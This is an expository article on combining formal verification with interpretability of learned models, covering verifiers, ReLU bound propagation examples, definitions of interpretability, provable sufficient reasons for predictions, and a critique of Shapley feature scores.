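# Interpretability as a goal of the formal analysis of learned models

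## What does it mean to analyse a learned model formally?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, most of them weights. Training sets the weights so that the outputs fit a body of examples, and the resulting fixed function is the learned model. Because nobody picks the weights by hand, people usually cannot tell from inspecting them why the model gives one answer rather than another. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain such models in terms a person can follow. Formal analysis comes from computer science, where engineers use logic and mathematics to prove that a program meets its requirements. Such a proof covers every input of a stated kind, not only those someone thought to test. The two fields overlap when an explanation of a model is precise enough to prove or to refute with a counterexample.

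A formal statement may concern the learning algorithm, the learned model or the training data. The learning algorithm maps data to weights, and the weights fix the learned model, which maps inputs to outputs. Suppose a hospital trains a network to find fractures in X-ray images. A statement about the algorithm would be that, run on any data of a certain kind, it produces weights with a certain structure. A statement about the learned model would be that no small change in brightness alters its output for a given image. A statement about the training data would be that this output would have been the same if any one patient's images had been left out of training. Most of the literature deals with the learned model. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, found that the large majority of methods verify trained neural networks, and they called training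 and data preparation "critical but often neglected".

### Specifications and verifiers

A specification is a precise statement of what must hold, and for which inputs. It usually names a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, and requires that a network f produce an output f(x) in Y for every x in X. The verification problem is to decide whether a given network meets a given specification. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that it does. An input in X whose output falls outside Y is a counterexample, and a single counterexample proves that the network does not meet the specification.

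A verifier is sound if it never approves a false statement, and complete if it proves every true one. Urban and Miné treat soundness as a requirement on all formal methods. Completeness is harder to achieve because no tool can decide correctness for every program. Designers therefore give up full automation, restrict the kind of program, or accept that the tool will sometimes fail to verify a correct one. When a sound but incomplete verifier finds no proof, the specification may be false, or it may be true but the method may be unable to prove it.

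Soundness is also less secure in practice than its definition suggests. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers every year on common problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a tool gained 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one, and that eight of the thirteen tools drew at least one penalty in the main track. That count includes answers without a valid counterexample, so it overstates the number of false proofs. Rounding causes some of the difficulty. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but computers round when they run the network, so an input very close to the boundary of a specification can land on either side. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, under which two contradictory answers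 could in principle both count as correct. The organisers tightened the rule in 2026 but acknowledge that borderline cases remain.

How useful a proof is depends on the set X of inputs it covers. A claim about one input needs no verifier, since anyone can check it by running the model. Verifiers are mostly used for claims about regions of inputs. The typical example is local robustness, which requires an image classifier to assign the same class to every image within a distance ε of a given one. Even such a region can contain too many images to check one by one. If each of the 3,072 values in a small colour image may stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, there are up to 3^3072 images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

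Claims about a distribution are weaker and easier to establish. They state that the model behaves properly with at least a given probability when its inputs come from a specified distribution, and random sampling can support them. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, considers such guarantees more feasible for complex systems. It also warns that they can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the input distribution that may not hold in use.

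Claims about all inputs are realistic when the input space is small, as with some controllers in the competition whose state has two to six dimensions. The input space of a language model is enormous. The model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10^47 sequences of length ten. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that for any sound verifier that treats the model as a black box, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of inputs in the worst case. This is because the model could misbehave on the one sequence the verifier skipped. The bound does not apply to a verifier that reads the weights, because the weights may allow it to rule out a vast number of inputs in one step.

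### ReLU networks and a worked example

Much of the work on verification concerns networks built from the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A layer takes a vector h, computes Wh + b from a weight matrix W and a vector b, and applies ReLU to each coordinate. Each coordinate is a neuron. A neuron is off when its input is negative, and outputs zero; otherwise it is on and passes its input through unchanged. For any fixed on/off pattern of the neurons, the network computes a linear function plus a constant, so its graph consists of flat pieces joined at creases.

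A network with N such neurons has at most 2^N patterns. A program could in principle check them all, which is why complete verifiers for ReLU networks exist. But even the small networks of ACAS Xu, which issue turn advisories to aircraft, have 300 neurons each and so up to 2^300 patterns, far too many to enumerate. A method that is fast on every network is also unlikely to be found. One benchmark in the competition encodes logical formulas as ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A verifier that was always fast could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied, and nobody knows a method that does this.

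A network with two neurons is enough to show how a verifier works and how it fails. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2,

and let the specification be that f(x) ≤ 1.2 throughout. The specification is true. For x up to 1 the second neuron is off and f(x) = x. Beyond 1 both neurons are on and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The range of f is therefore [0, 1].

Interval arithmetic, the simplest sound method, replaces every quantity with a lower and an upper bound. The first neuron lies in [0, 2]. The input of the second lies in [−1, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting these intervals gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2 for f. No value of f falls outside these bounds, but they do not prove f ≤ 1.2. f cannot reach 2, because that would require x = 2 in the first neuron and x ≤ 1 in the second, but interval arithmetic does not track that both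 neurons depend on the same x.

The remedy is to split the input range at x = 1, where the second neuron switches on, and to keep the neurons as linear expressions in x. If we split the range but still use plain intervals, the piece from 1 to 2 gives [1, 2] minus [0, 1], which is [0, 2]. With linear expressions, the same piece gives x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1.

One common way to store such expressions is a zonotope, which *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines as a centre plus a set of directions, each multiplied by a free number between −1 and 1. On the piece from 1 to 2, x becomes 1.5 + 0.5e, where e is the free number. The neurons become 1.5 + 0.5e and 0.5 + 0.5e, so e cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The second neuron is not linear over the whole range, so without the split the method must enclose it between two parallel lines,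 (x − 1)/2 and x/2, which loses some precision.

| Method | Bounds on f over [0, 2] | Proves f ≤ 1.2? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, no split | [−1, 2] | No |
| Intervals, split at 1 | [0, 2] | No |
| Zonotope, no split | [0, 1.5] | No |
| Linear expressions, split at 1 | [0, 1] | Yes |

All four rows of the table are sound, but three fail to prove a true property. In a deep network, the slack from one layer feeds into the next, so the bounds tend to widen with depth. The best verifiers limit this widening with the same two techniques at scale. α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026, pushes linear bounds through the network and, where they are too loose, splits the problem into cases (branch and bound).

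### The parts inside a network

An activation is a value that a network computes on the way from input to output, such as the two neuron outputs in the example. Most language models are transformers, which hold one long vector of activations for each token. In GPT-2, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019, the vector has 768 entries. In each block of the transformer, an attention layer first adds information from other tokens to each vector, and then a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds a function of the token's own vector. Single neurons in the MLP are hard to interpret because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text.

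Attention layers consist of attention heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2. For each token, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It scores the current token and each one before it by taking the dot product of the current token's query with that token's key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the average of the values under these weights. The weights therefore show which positions the head takes information from, and the values determine what it takes. So a claim such as "this head copies from the previous word" is about numbers that one can compute. Heads are awkward to verify, though, because they multiply activations with one another and then apply softmax, and neither operation splits into a few linear pieces as ReLU does.

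A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computation that is said to produce a given behaviour. Its nodes may be heads, neurons or whole layers, and its edges are the connections that carry values between them. In the two-neuron example, the first neuron alone is a circuit for f on [0, 1], since the second contributes nothing there. The same circuit is wrong on [0, 2], because at x = 2 it gives 2 and the network gives 1. A claim about a circuit therefore means little unless the inputs it covers are specified.

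Patching tests such claims by replacing some internal activations with other values and observing the output. The replacement may come from a run on a different input. For example, the second neuron's value at x = 0.5 is zero. Inserting that value into the run at x = 2 changes the output from 1 to 2, so the neuron matters at x = 2. Researchers also set activations to zero or to their mean, which they often call ablation, and the choice can change the result of the test. On [0, 1], setting the second neuron to zero leaves f unchanged. Its mean over [0, 2], with all x equally likely, is 1/4, and inserting that value makes every output on [0, 1] too low by 1/4. The circuit therefore passes the test with zero and fails the test with the mean. Faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the model computes, is always relative to a stated set of inputs or interventions, which in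 most experiments is a sample.

### Where proof and interpretability meet

A proof can check an explanation of a model once the explanation is written as a specification. For example, "On [0, 1] the network copies its input" is an explanation of f, and the matching specification is |f(x) − x| ≤ δ for all x in [0, 1]. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Many published explanations rely on a substitute network. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, reconstructs a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, and people then label the features. The labels are informative about the model only as far as the substitute matches it. Ladner and Althoff built a network that computes the difference between the original and the substitute, and used a verifier to check whether every coordinate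 of that difference stays within some bound δ. The bound had to hold throughout a region of activations around a sentence, meant to cover versions of the sentence with words replaced by synonyms.

They certified a δ below 1 for the autoencoder at layer 1 of GPT-2. This was about as large as the shifts that such rewordings cause in the model's activations. The gap grew in later layers. Direct searches for bad cases also found larger errors there, so loose bounds don't fully explain the growth. Retraining the autoencoder at layer 6 with the verifier's bound in the training objective cut the certified error by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the twenty most active features provably stayed among the top twenty.

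The guarantee also has a gap, because verifiers do not yet scale to the full model. Ladner and Althoff therefore fitted a region to the activations at each layer separately instead of carrying the original set of sentences through all the earlier layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works at a similar scale, certifying bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2 for five sample inputs.

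An explanation can also shorten a proof. The two-neuron network copies x up to 1 and then stays flat, because the second neuron cancels the growth of the first. Someone who knows this can split the input range at 1 and use the cancellation to prove f ≤ 1 in two cases. Without this knowledge, one could divide the range from 1 to 2 into equal pieces and apply plain intervals to each. Pieces of width w give the upper bound 1 + w, so proving f ≤ 1.2 takes six cases in all and proving f ≤ 1.01 takes 101. No finite number of pieces proves f ≤ 1. In a network this small, branch and bound would find the right split without an explanation. With thousands of neurons, this search is the reason verification takes so much computation. Research on compact proofs, which take much less computation to check than running the model on every input, investigates whether understanding can replace some of the search.

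### The present reach of verifiers

Most networks in the 2026 competition had between a few thousand and a few million parameters. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties let only a single pixel vary. On two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, it solved 123 of 200 problems. Architecture and the size of the input region evidently matter at least as much as the parameter count. Another tool reported solving all 200, but that benchmark excluded nearly all cases with known counterexamples, so it would hardly have exposed a verifier that wrongly approved everything.

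The expert report *Science of Safe AI* identifies scale as a serious obstacle to formal verification. It adds that the properties people care about often have no analytical form, so the verifier has no specification to check against. The report recommends richer specification languages, work that unites robustness with explainability, and more mature interpretability methods, since current interpretability studies are sometimes limited to toy examples.

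Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda with more than 100 contributors, hold that present methods cannot give strong assurances about the behaviour of the most capable systems. They would like quantitative bounds comparable to those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. They regard it as unsettled whether interpretability has practical advantages over simpler ways to diagnose and edit models, and they ask for evidence that it does. They also propose combining interpretability with formal analysis by distilling the algorithms that networks learn into ordinary code, which the more mature tools of software verification could then check.

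## Which goals of interpretability can be stated formally?

The word "interpretability" covers several goals, and a proof can only help with those that someone has stated precisely. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used the word for different and sometimes conflicting ideas, and concluded that it had "no formal technical meaning". He sorted these ideas into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc (after-the-fact) explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from a model after training, for example from a written reason, a picture of the image regions that mattered, or a similar case. A decision can have either one without the other. For example, people often explain their own decisions, although nobody can trace the brain processes that produced them.

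Lipton describes transparency at three levels. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns training. One can prove that training a linear model reaches a unique solution, but there is no such guarantee for deep learning. "Reasonable time" is vague, and the size of a model is ambiguous, since a decision tree with a vast number of nodes may need only a few steps for any one input. Lipton denies that linear models or decision trees are interpretable by nature, since one with enough inputs or branches can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

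In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and add that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They say that researchers have formalised some of the aims interpretability serves, such as fairness and privacy, in some areas, but that in many cases formal definitions are still missing. They argue that people want explanations because the formal statement of the problem is incomplete, as when nobody can list every way a self-driving car might fail.

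Anyone who could state an aim such as fairness exactly could check a model for it directly, without an explanation. A formal approach can still help when the aim can't be stated exactly, because the formal statement only has to relate the explanation to the model. For example, a verifier could prove that a loan model uses only income and debt, and a person could then judge whether such a model is fair.

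### Five things to fix

An explanation can be checked once its author has specified what it explains, the language it uses, the relation it must have to the model, the inputs it covers and how its size is measured. One example is the claim that the two-neuron network f from the previous section copies its input on [0, 1]. This claim explains the function f rather than the network's neurons or training. Its language is linear expressions in x, the relation is |f(x) − x| ≤ δ, the inputs are [0, 1], and its size is one linear piece. If the inputs are [0, 2] instead, the best single line is x/2 + 1/4, which is off by as much as 1/4, and an exact description takes two pieces.

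A formal definition of an explanation must limit its size. Without a limit, a copy of all the network's weights would count as a perfect explanation, because it agrees with the network on every input. The size an explanation needs also depends on which inputs it must cover. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) considers explanations that name a set of features sufficient for a prediction. To prove sufficiency, a program must consider all combinations of the other features, including ones that never occur, such as a ten-year-old with a mortgage. This makes the explanations needlessly long and hard for people to use. The proposed remedy is to use background knowledge about which combinations are possible.

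Authors often don't specify what they are explaining, and this causes mistakes. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. Let Y and X₂ be independent quantities, and let X₁ = Y − X₂. The best linear model for predicting Y is X₁ + X₂, which recovers Y exactly. X₂ is important in the function, since raising it by one while holding X₁ fixed raises the output by one, but it is not important in the data, since X₂ on its own carries no information about Y. Raising X₂ in the real system would also leave the output unchanged, because X₁ would fall by the same amount.

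Haufe and colleagues give a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure changes with age. A good model then uses age to correct the blood pressure reading. Many popular feature-importance methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, give a variable like age a non-zero score. The score may correctly describe the model's function, but a doctor who takes it as evidence that age affects the disease will be wrong. For purposes like the doctor's, Haufe and colleagues propose the formal condition that a feature may receive a significant non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the target.

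### Inference equivariance

A common informal idea is that a model is interpretable if its user can predict what it will do. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn this idea into a definition, which they call inference equivariance. It has three ingredients: the model m, a function h that represents the user's reasoning, and a translation τ from the model's variables into the user's terms. The model is interpretable for this user under this translation if and only if

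h(τ(x)) = τ(m(x)) for every input x.

The left side translates the input, and the user then draws a conclusion from it. The right side runs the model and translates its output. When the two results are equal for every input, mathematicians say that the diagram of the four steps commutes.

In the example, a model reads two binary features of an object and outputs 0 or 1. The translation renames X₁ as "one", X₂ as "red" and the output Y as "even". If the objects are images of zeros and ones, a user who knows that zero is even and one is odd can work out the answer without the model.

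| Image | X₁, X₂ | Model's output Y | Output in the user's terms | User's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero | 0, 1 | 1 | Even | Even |
| Zero, not red | 0, 0 | 1 | Even | Even |
| One, not red | 1, 0 | 0 | Not even | Not even |

The two routes agree in all three rows. The definition also covers a red one, with features (1, 1), which the example omits. The user would call it "not even", so if the model output 1 for it, the equation would fail and the model would be only partially interpretable for this user.

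Every function satisfies the definition for some user, since h may be a copy of m and τ may change nothing. Barbiero and colleagues accept this because they view interpretability as always relative to a user, but it means that the definition has no measure of size. Any limit on complexity must therefore come from a restriction on h.

Checking the equation one input at a time is again infeasible because a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels has 2^100 possible values, or about 10^30. (Barbiero and colleagues wrongly say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at about 10^80.) But if h and τ are explicit functions, the equation is a specification, and a verifier could try to prove it with a method like the one Ladner and Althoff used to bound the gap between a language model and its substitute.

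Barbiero and colleagues prefer to solve this by placing a few concepts between the pixels and the output. A table with a row for every combination of ten yes-or-no concepts has only 1,024 rows, and it is sufficient if the concepts retain everything relevant to the output. However, someone still has to check the step from pixels to concepts, which again takes pixels as its inputs.

### Four symmetries and a bounded user

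A user who can predict a model's outputs may still not know how the model produces them. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, therefore treat inference equivariance as necessary but insufficient for interpretability, and set four conditions. They call these conditions symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation.

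Inference equivariance remains, but h must come from a given class of models that the user can reason with. Information invariance requires a compressed version Z of the input X that holds far less information than X but keeps everything relevant to the output Y. Formally, I(Y; X | Z) = 0, which means that X adds no information about Y once Z is known. If the task is to tell cats from dogs, for example, Z should leave out the brightness of a single pixel.

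Concept-closure invariance concerns the translation. A concept here pairs a set of sentences with a set of objects, where the objects are exactly those for which all the sentences hold, and the sentences are exactly those that hold for all the objects. It is sound to translate "black" as "noir", which picks out the same objects, but not as "un". Structural invariance requires the model to have the same structural properties, such as linearity, as the user's mental models.

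Because of this last condition, the same model can be interpretable for one user and not for another. Suppose a model computes a score α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β from two binary inputs and turns the score into a probability. The score is α + β when exactly one input is 1, and β otherwise. A student can reason only with linear scores w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. To match the model when at most one input is 1, the student needs b = β and w₁ = w₂ = α, which gives 2α + β instead of β when both inputs are 1. So no linear score matches the model unless α is zero. A researcher who can also use the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) can match all four cases, because this term equals x₁x₂ on binary inputs. The model is therefore interpretable for the researcher but not for the student.

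Barbiero and colleagues hypothesise, but do not claim to have proved, that the four conditions suffice. The conditions are strict. For example, they exclude sparse autoencoders on the grounds that the functions involved lack a well-defined structure that a user could reason about.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) starts from an explicit description of the user and arrives at three conditions instead of four. Its "bounded formal user" has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way to assign values to them, and limited time or computing power. Such a user might score an apple 0.9 for "round" and 0.3 for "small", and multiply these to get 0.27 for "small and round". A rule that joins a thousand concepts would be well formed but too long for a person to use.

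One condition is that model and user agree on concepts: any change to an object that raises the user's score for "round" must also raise the model's. Only the direction has to match, since the scale of such scores is arbitrary. Another is that the output depends on the concepts alone, so a change that leaves every concept score as it was must leave the output as it was. The remaining condition keeps the function from concepts to output within a family that the user can handle. Barbiero and colleagues describe the family by the transformations that leave its members unchanged. Linear functions, for example, satisfy

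f(c) = ½ (f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)) for every δ,

whereas f(c) = c² turns into c² + δ² on the right-hand side and so fails.

Each condition yields a number that measures how badly a model violates it. For dependence on concepts, the number is 0 if every small change that moves the output also moves some concept, and 1 if the two are unrelated. Barbiero and colleagues applied this measure to the language model Qwen2.5, treating its chain of thought (the reasoning text it produces with an answer) as the explanation. The violation was consistently above 0.8, which suggests that the answer depended mostly on information outside the text. The measure uses gradients at particular prompts, so it is evidence only about small changes near those prompts.

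### Five goals as formal statements

Most research pursues narrower goals that don't refer to a user. In Barbiero and colleagues' comparison, circuits and causal abstraction meet none of the three conditions, because they describe part of a network's computation without constraining it. They can still support exact claims about the network. The table below gives a typical statement for each of five goals, where f is the learned model and x is an input.

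| Goal | Formal statement | Inputs covered | Kind of checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one prediction | Every input that agrees with x on a set S of features gets the same prediction as x | All inputs that share those values with x | Logic solver or verifier |
| A faithful circuit | With everything outside the circuit patched in a stated way, the output stays within δ of f(x) | A region of inputs, or a sample | Verifier for a region, measurement for a sample |
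| A faithful algorithm | Changing a variable of the algorithm has the same effect on the output as the matching change inside the network (causal abstraction) | A stated set of inputs and interventions | Enumeration if the set is small, otherwise sampling |
| An explained accuracy figure | The accuracy of f on a stated distribution is at least b | The whole distribution, on average | A sound program that derives b from the weights |
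| Attribution to data | Training without a set S of examples would change the output at x by a, up to an error ε | Usually one test input, with a family of altered training sets | Retraining on some of those sets, or a proof about the learning algorithm |

Trivial answers satisfy several of these statements. The set of all features is always a sufficient reason, and the whole network is always a faithful circuit. Researchers therefore also require explanations to use few features, edges or variables. Even then, several explanations may pass the same test, so researchers also ask whether only one is consistent with the evidence (identifiability).

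The accuracy figure is a special case because a statement such as "the model's accuracy is at least 90%" contains no explanation. An explanation matters here only because it can shorten the proof. Attribution to data differs from the other goals because it concerns the learning algorithm. Reading the weights of one finished model is generally not enough to check an attribution claim, since the claim is about another model, which may never have been trained.

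### What no checker settles

None of these checkers can show that a person understands the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest testing this directly, for example by giving people an explanation and an input and asking them to predict the model's output. This is close to inference equivariance with a real person in place of h. They distinguish such tests from experiments with experts doing their actual work, and from evaluations that use a formal definition as a proxy, without people. They argue that the proxy is most appropriate after experiments with people have validated it.

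*STL* (2023) tested whether people can validate a system from its specification in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen over time. The results suggest that such specifications are not inherently interpretable to humans, and that experts in formal methods were overconfident about how interpretable they are. Intuition is therefore a poor substitute for these experiments. A program can check a claim written in an exact language, but that language may make the claim harder for a person to read.

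A checker also cannot establish, from the model alone, that a concept's label fits its meaning. Barbiero and colleagues describe a model with Latin labels that classifies a digit as "unum" and not "nulla", and infers that it is even. The translation sends "unum" to "zero" and "nulla" to "one". The diagram commutes because the original inference and its translation both lead to "even", yet "unum" means one and "nulla" means none. A reader who trusted the Latin labels would think the model had inferred "even" from a one, when it had inferred it from a zero.

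Information from outside the model can expose such errors. In their work on the Standard Interpretable Model, Barbiero and colleagues made copies of a digit with steadily increasing redness and asked two models that process images and text, Moondream2 and Qwen2, which of two copies was redder. The answers often contradicted the known order and could change when the pictures swapped places. This test was possible because redness has a known scale. For a concept such as "deceptive" or "harmful", someone would first have to supply the correct order.

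The assumed user may also differ from any real one. In the example of the student and the researcher, whether a model is interpretable depends entirely on what each can reason with, which the definition takes as given. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that whether a model satisfies a given set of premises about the user is a mathematical question, but that the choice of premises depends on the user and calls for user studies.

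Critics can object that formal definitions replace the human question with one that suits a program. Barbiero and colleagues cite Murphy's view that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) points out that people commonly accept explanations from one another without a guarantee of correctness. They look for coherence, and because explanation is interactive, a contradiction is not in itself a failure. On this view, a proof of faithfulness may not give listeners what they were looking for. But a coherent explanation can be false, and a listener who judges by coherence will not notice. This is a reason to check faithfulness separately, though a faithful explanation may still be unhelpful.

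The main reply is that informal methods make the same replacement implicitly. Haufe and colleagues note that the original work on LIME never defined which features should be highlighted. The algorithm itself defines importance, so no result could count as a mistake. Most such methods also assume, often tacitly, that the features are statistically independent. Barbiero and colleagues answer Murphy that three of their four symmetries refer explicitly to the user, so a general definition can still give different results for different people.

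The reply is convincing but incomplete. Experiments can test an assumption that is stated openly, but someone still has to run them, and the main experiments on the Standard Interpretable Model measure models, not people. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as information that is "provably correct" and that measurably helps a representative of a target group understand a given thing, in a given context and for a given goal. By that definition, anyone who proved a statement in the table of goals would still have to measure whether it helps readers understand.

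## How can the reasons for a single prediction be proved?

Someone who asks why a model refused a loan may want to know which facts in the application settled the matter, or what would have had to be different for the model to approve it. Both questions have exact versions. Let κ be a classifier with features 1 to m, and let v be an input with prediction κ(v) = c. A set S of features is a sufficient reason for the prediction if

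for every input x: if x_i = v_i for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

A set Y of features is a contrastive explanation if

for some input x: x_i = v_i for all i outside Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives these definitions and focuses on minimal sets, which no longer qualify if any feature is removed. If S is sufficient, so is every set that contains it, because fixing more features leaves fewer inputs to consider. To show that a sufficient set S is minimal, it is therefore enough to check that removing any single feature makes it insufficient, without checking every subset.

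The classifier "x₁ and (x₂ or x₃)" predicts 1 at the input (1, 1, 1). Features 1 and 2 together are sufficient for this prediction, since x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 give 1 whatever x₃ is. Features 1 and 3 are sufficient for the same reason. Feature 1 alone is not sufficient, because x₂ and x₃ could both be 0, and features 2 and 3 together are not, because x₁ could be 0. The minimal sufficient reasons are therefore {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The minimal contrastive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}, because setting x₁ to 0 changes the prediction, and so does setting both x₂ and x₃ to 0, but changing only x₂ or only x₃ does not.

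Each list determines the other. Suppose S has no feature in common with some contrastive set Y. The input that changes the prediction differs from v only inside Y, so it agrees with v on all of S, and S is not sufficient. Conversely, if S is not sufficient, some input agrees with v on S and gets a different prediction, so the features outside S form a contrastive set that has no feature in common with S. A set is therefore sufficient if and only if it contains at least one feature from every contrastive set. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set. The minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal contrastive sets, and the same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the minimal contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient reasons. In the example, the minimal hitting sets of {1} and {2, 3} are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and the minimal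 hitting sets of {1, 2} and {1, 3} are {1} and {2, 3}.

Programs use this duality to list all explanations of a prediction, since each explanation of one kind narrows the search for explanations of the other kind. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) establishes a similar duality for circuits.

Minimal reasons can be hard to see even in a model that anyone can read. Marques-Silva discusses a small decision tree with five binary features. For the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), the path through the tree tests all five, so a person reading the path would list them all as the explanation, but features 3 and 5 alone fix the prediction. In some trees, the path contains every feature while the minimal reason contains only one, which supports Lipton's doubt that decision trees are interpretable by nature.

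### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a minimal sufficient reason is the deletion algorithm. It starts with every feature fixed at its value in v and goes through the features in some order. At each step it lets one more feature vary, along with those it has already freed, and uses a verifier to check whether the prediction can change. If the verifier proves that it can't, the feature stays free. If there is a counterexample, the algorithm fixes the feature again and keeps it in the explanation. The run for the example, in the order 1, 2, 3, looks like this.

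| Feature under test | Features allowed to vary | Can the prediction change? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes, at (0, 1, 1) | Keep 1 |
| 2 | 2 | No | Free 2 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | Yes, at (1, 0, 0) | Keep 3 |

The result is {1, 3}. If feature 3 comes before feature 2, the result is {1, 2}. Each feature in the explanation also comes with a counterexample that shows one way to change the prediction.

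The table also shows why the algorithm can't test each feature separately and then free all those that pass. Features 2 and 3 would each pass alone, but the prediction can change when both vary. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that freeing several features based on individual checks is unsound.

The order in which the algorithm tests features can affect the size of the explanation as well as its members. For "x₁ or (x₂ and x₃)" at (1, 1, 1), the algorithm returns {2, 3} if it tests feature 1 first and {1} if it tests feature 1 last. Both sets are minimal, but only {1} is as small as possible. Finding a smallest explanation is computationally harder than finding a minimal one.

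If the verifier is sound, the features that remain are always sufficient. If it is also complete, they are minimal. When an incomplete verifier returns no answer, the algorithm must keep a feature it might otherwise have freed, so the explanation is still correct but may be larger than necessary.

For neural networks, researchers usually restrict the claim to a neighbourhood of the input, where the features outside S differ from their actual values by at most ε. Each query is then a local robustness problem of the kind that verifiers already handle. This restriction makes the reason weaker. If the network is robust to every change of size up to ε, the empty set is a sufficient reason, which does not explain why the network predicted this class. Explanation sizes are therefore comparable only at the same ε.

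### The case against Shapley scores

Many popular tools score each feature instead of identifying a set of features. One of the best known, SHAP, approximates Shapley values, a concept from game theory. For a set S of features, let the value function φ(S) be the average prediction over all inputs that agree with v on S. The Shapley value of feature i is the weighted average of φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S) over all sets S that don't contain i, with the same total weight for each size of S.

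Marques-Silva, drawing on joint work with Huang, argues that these scores can mislead people about which features matter. The argument relies on irrelevant features, which belong to no minimal sufficient reason and therefore, by the duality, to no minimal contrastive set. Such a feature is never needed to guarantee the prediction or to change it, so one would expect it to score zero, or at least to rank below the relevant features.

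His counterexample has four binary features. The classifier outputs 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly two of the first three features are 1, and 0 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 1, 1) it outputs 0. The only minimal sufficient reason for this output is {1, 2, 3}. While all three features are 1, the output is 0 whatever x₄ is, but if any of them may vary, setting it to 0 changes the output to 1. Feature 4 is therefore irrelevant. Its Shapley value follows from the averages below, with all inputs equally likely.

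| How many of features 1–3 are fixed at 1 | Average output, x₄ free | Average output, x₄ = 1 | Change due to feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four rows carry equal weight, so feature 4 scores 11/64, or about 0.17. The scores of all four features must add up to the actual output minus the overall average, which is 0 − 3/16 = −3/16. Features 1, 2 and 3 play identical roles and split the remainder equally, so each scores −23/192, or about −0.12. Feature 4 therefore has the largest score in absolute value, even though it is irrelevant.

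A defender of Shapley values can accept the arithmetic and reply that 0.17 is correct as a measure of average influence. The averages include inputs on which the first three features differ from their actual values, and x₄ does matter on those inputs. The criticism applies when people read the ranking as the reasons for this prediction, because they would then look first at a feature whose value makes no difference while the other three stay as they are. One small example also can't show how often this happens in practice.

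Later proposals keep Shapley's formula and change the value function. A value function that equals 1 when S is sufficient and 0 when it is not solves the problem. Irrelevant features then score zero, because adding one never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, and relevant features score above zero. In the example, features 1, 2 and 3 get 1/3 each and feature 4 gets 0. Averaging whether the prediction stays the same is not enough, because in the example this replaces φ with 1 − φ, which only changes the sign of every score.

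The new scores take a lot of computation, though. Sampling can estimate an average prediction, but determining whether a set is sufficient takes a proof, and m features have 2^m sets. The new value function also gives no more value to a set that fixes the prediction on 99% of inputs than to one that fixes nothing.

### Experiments on neural networks

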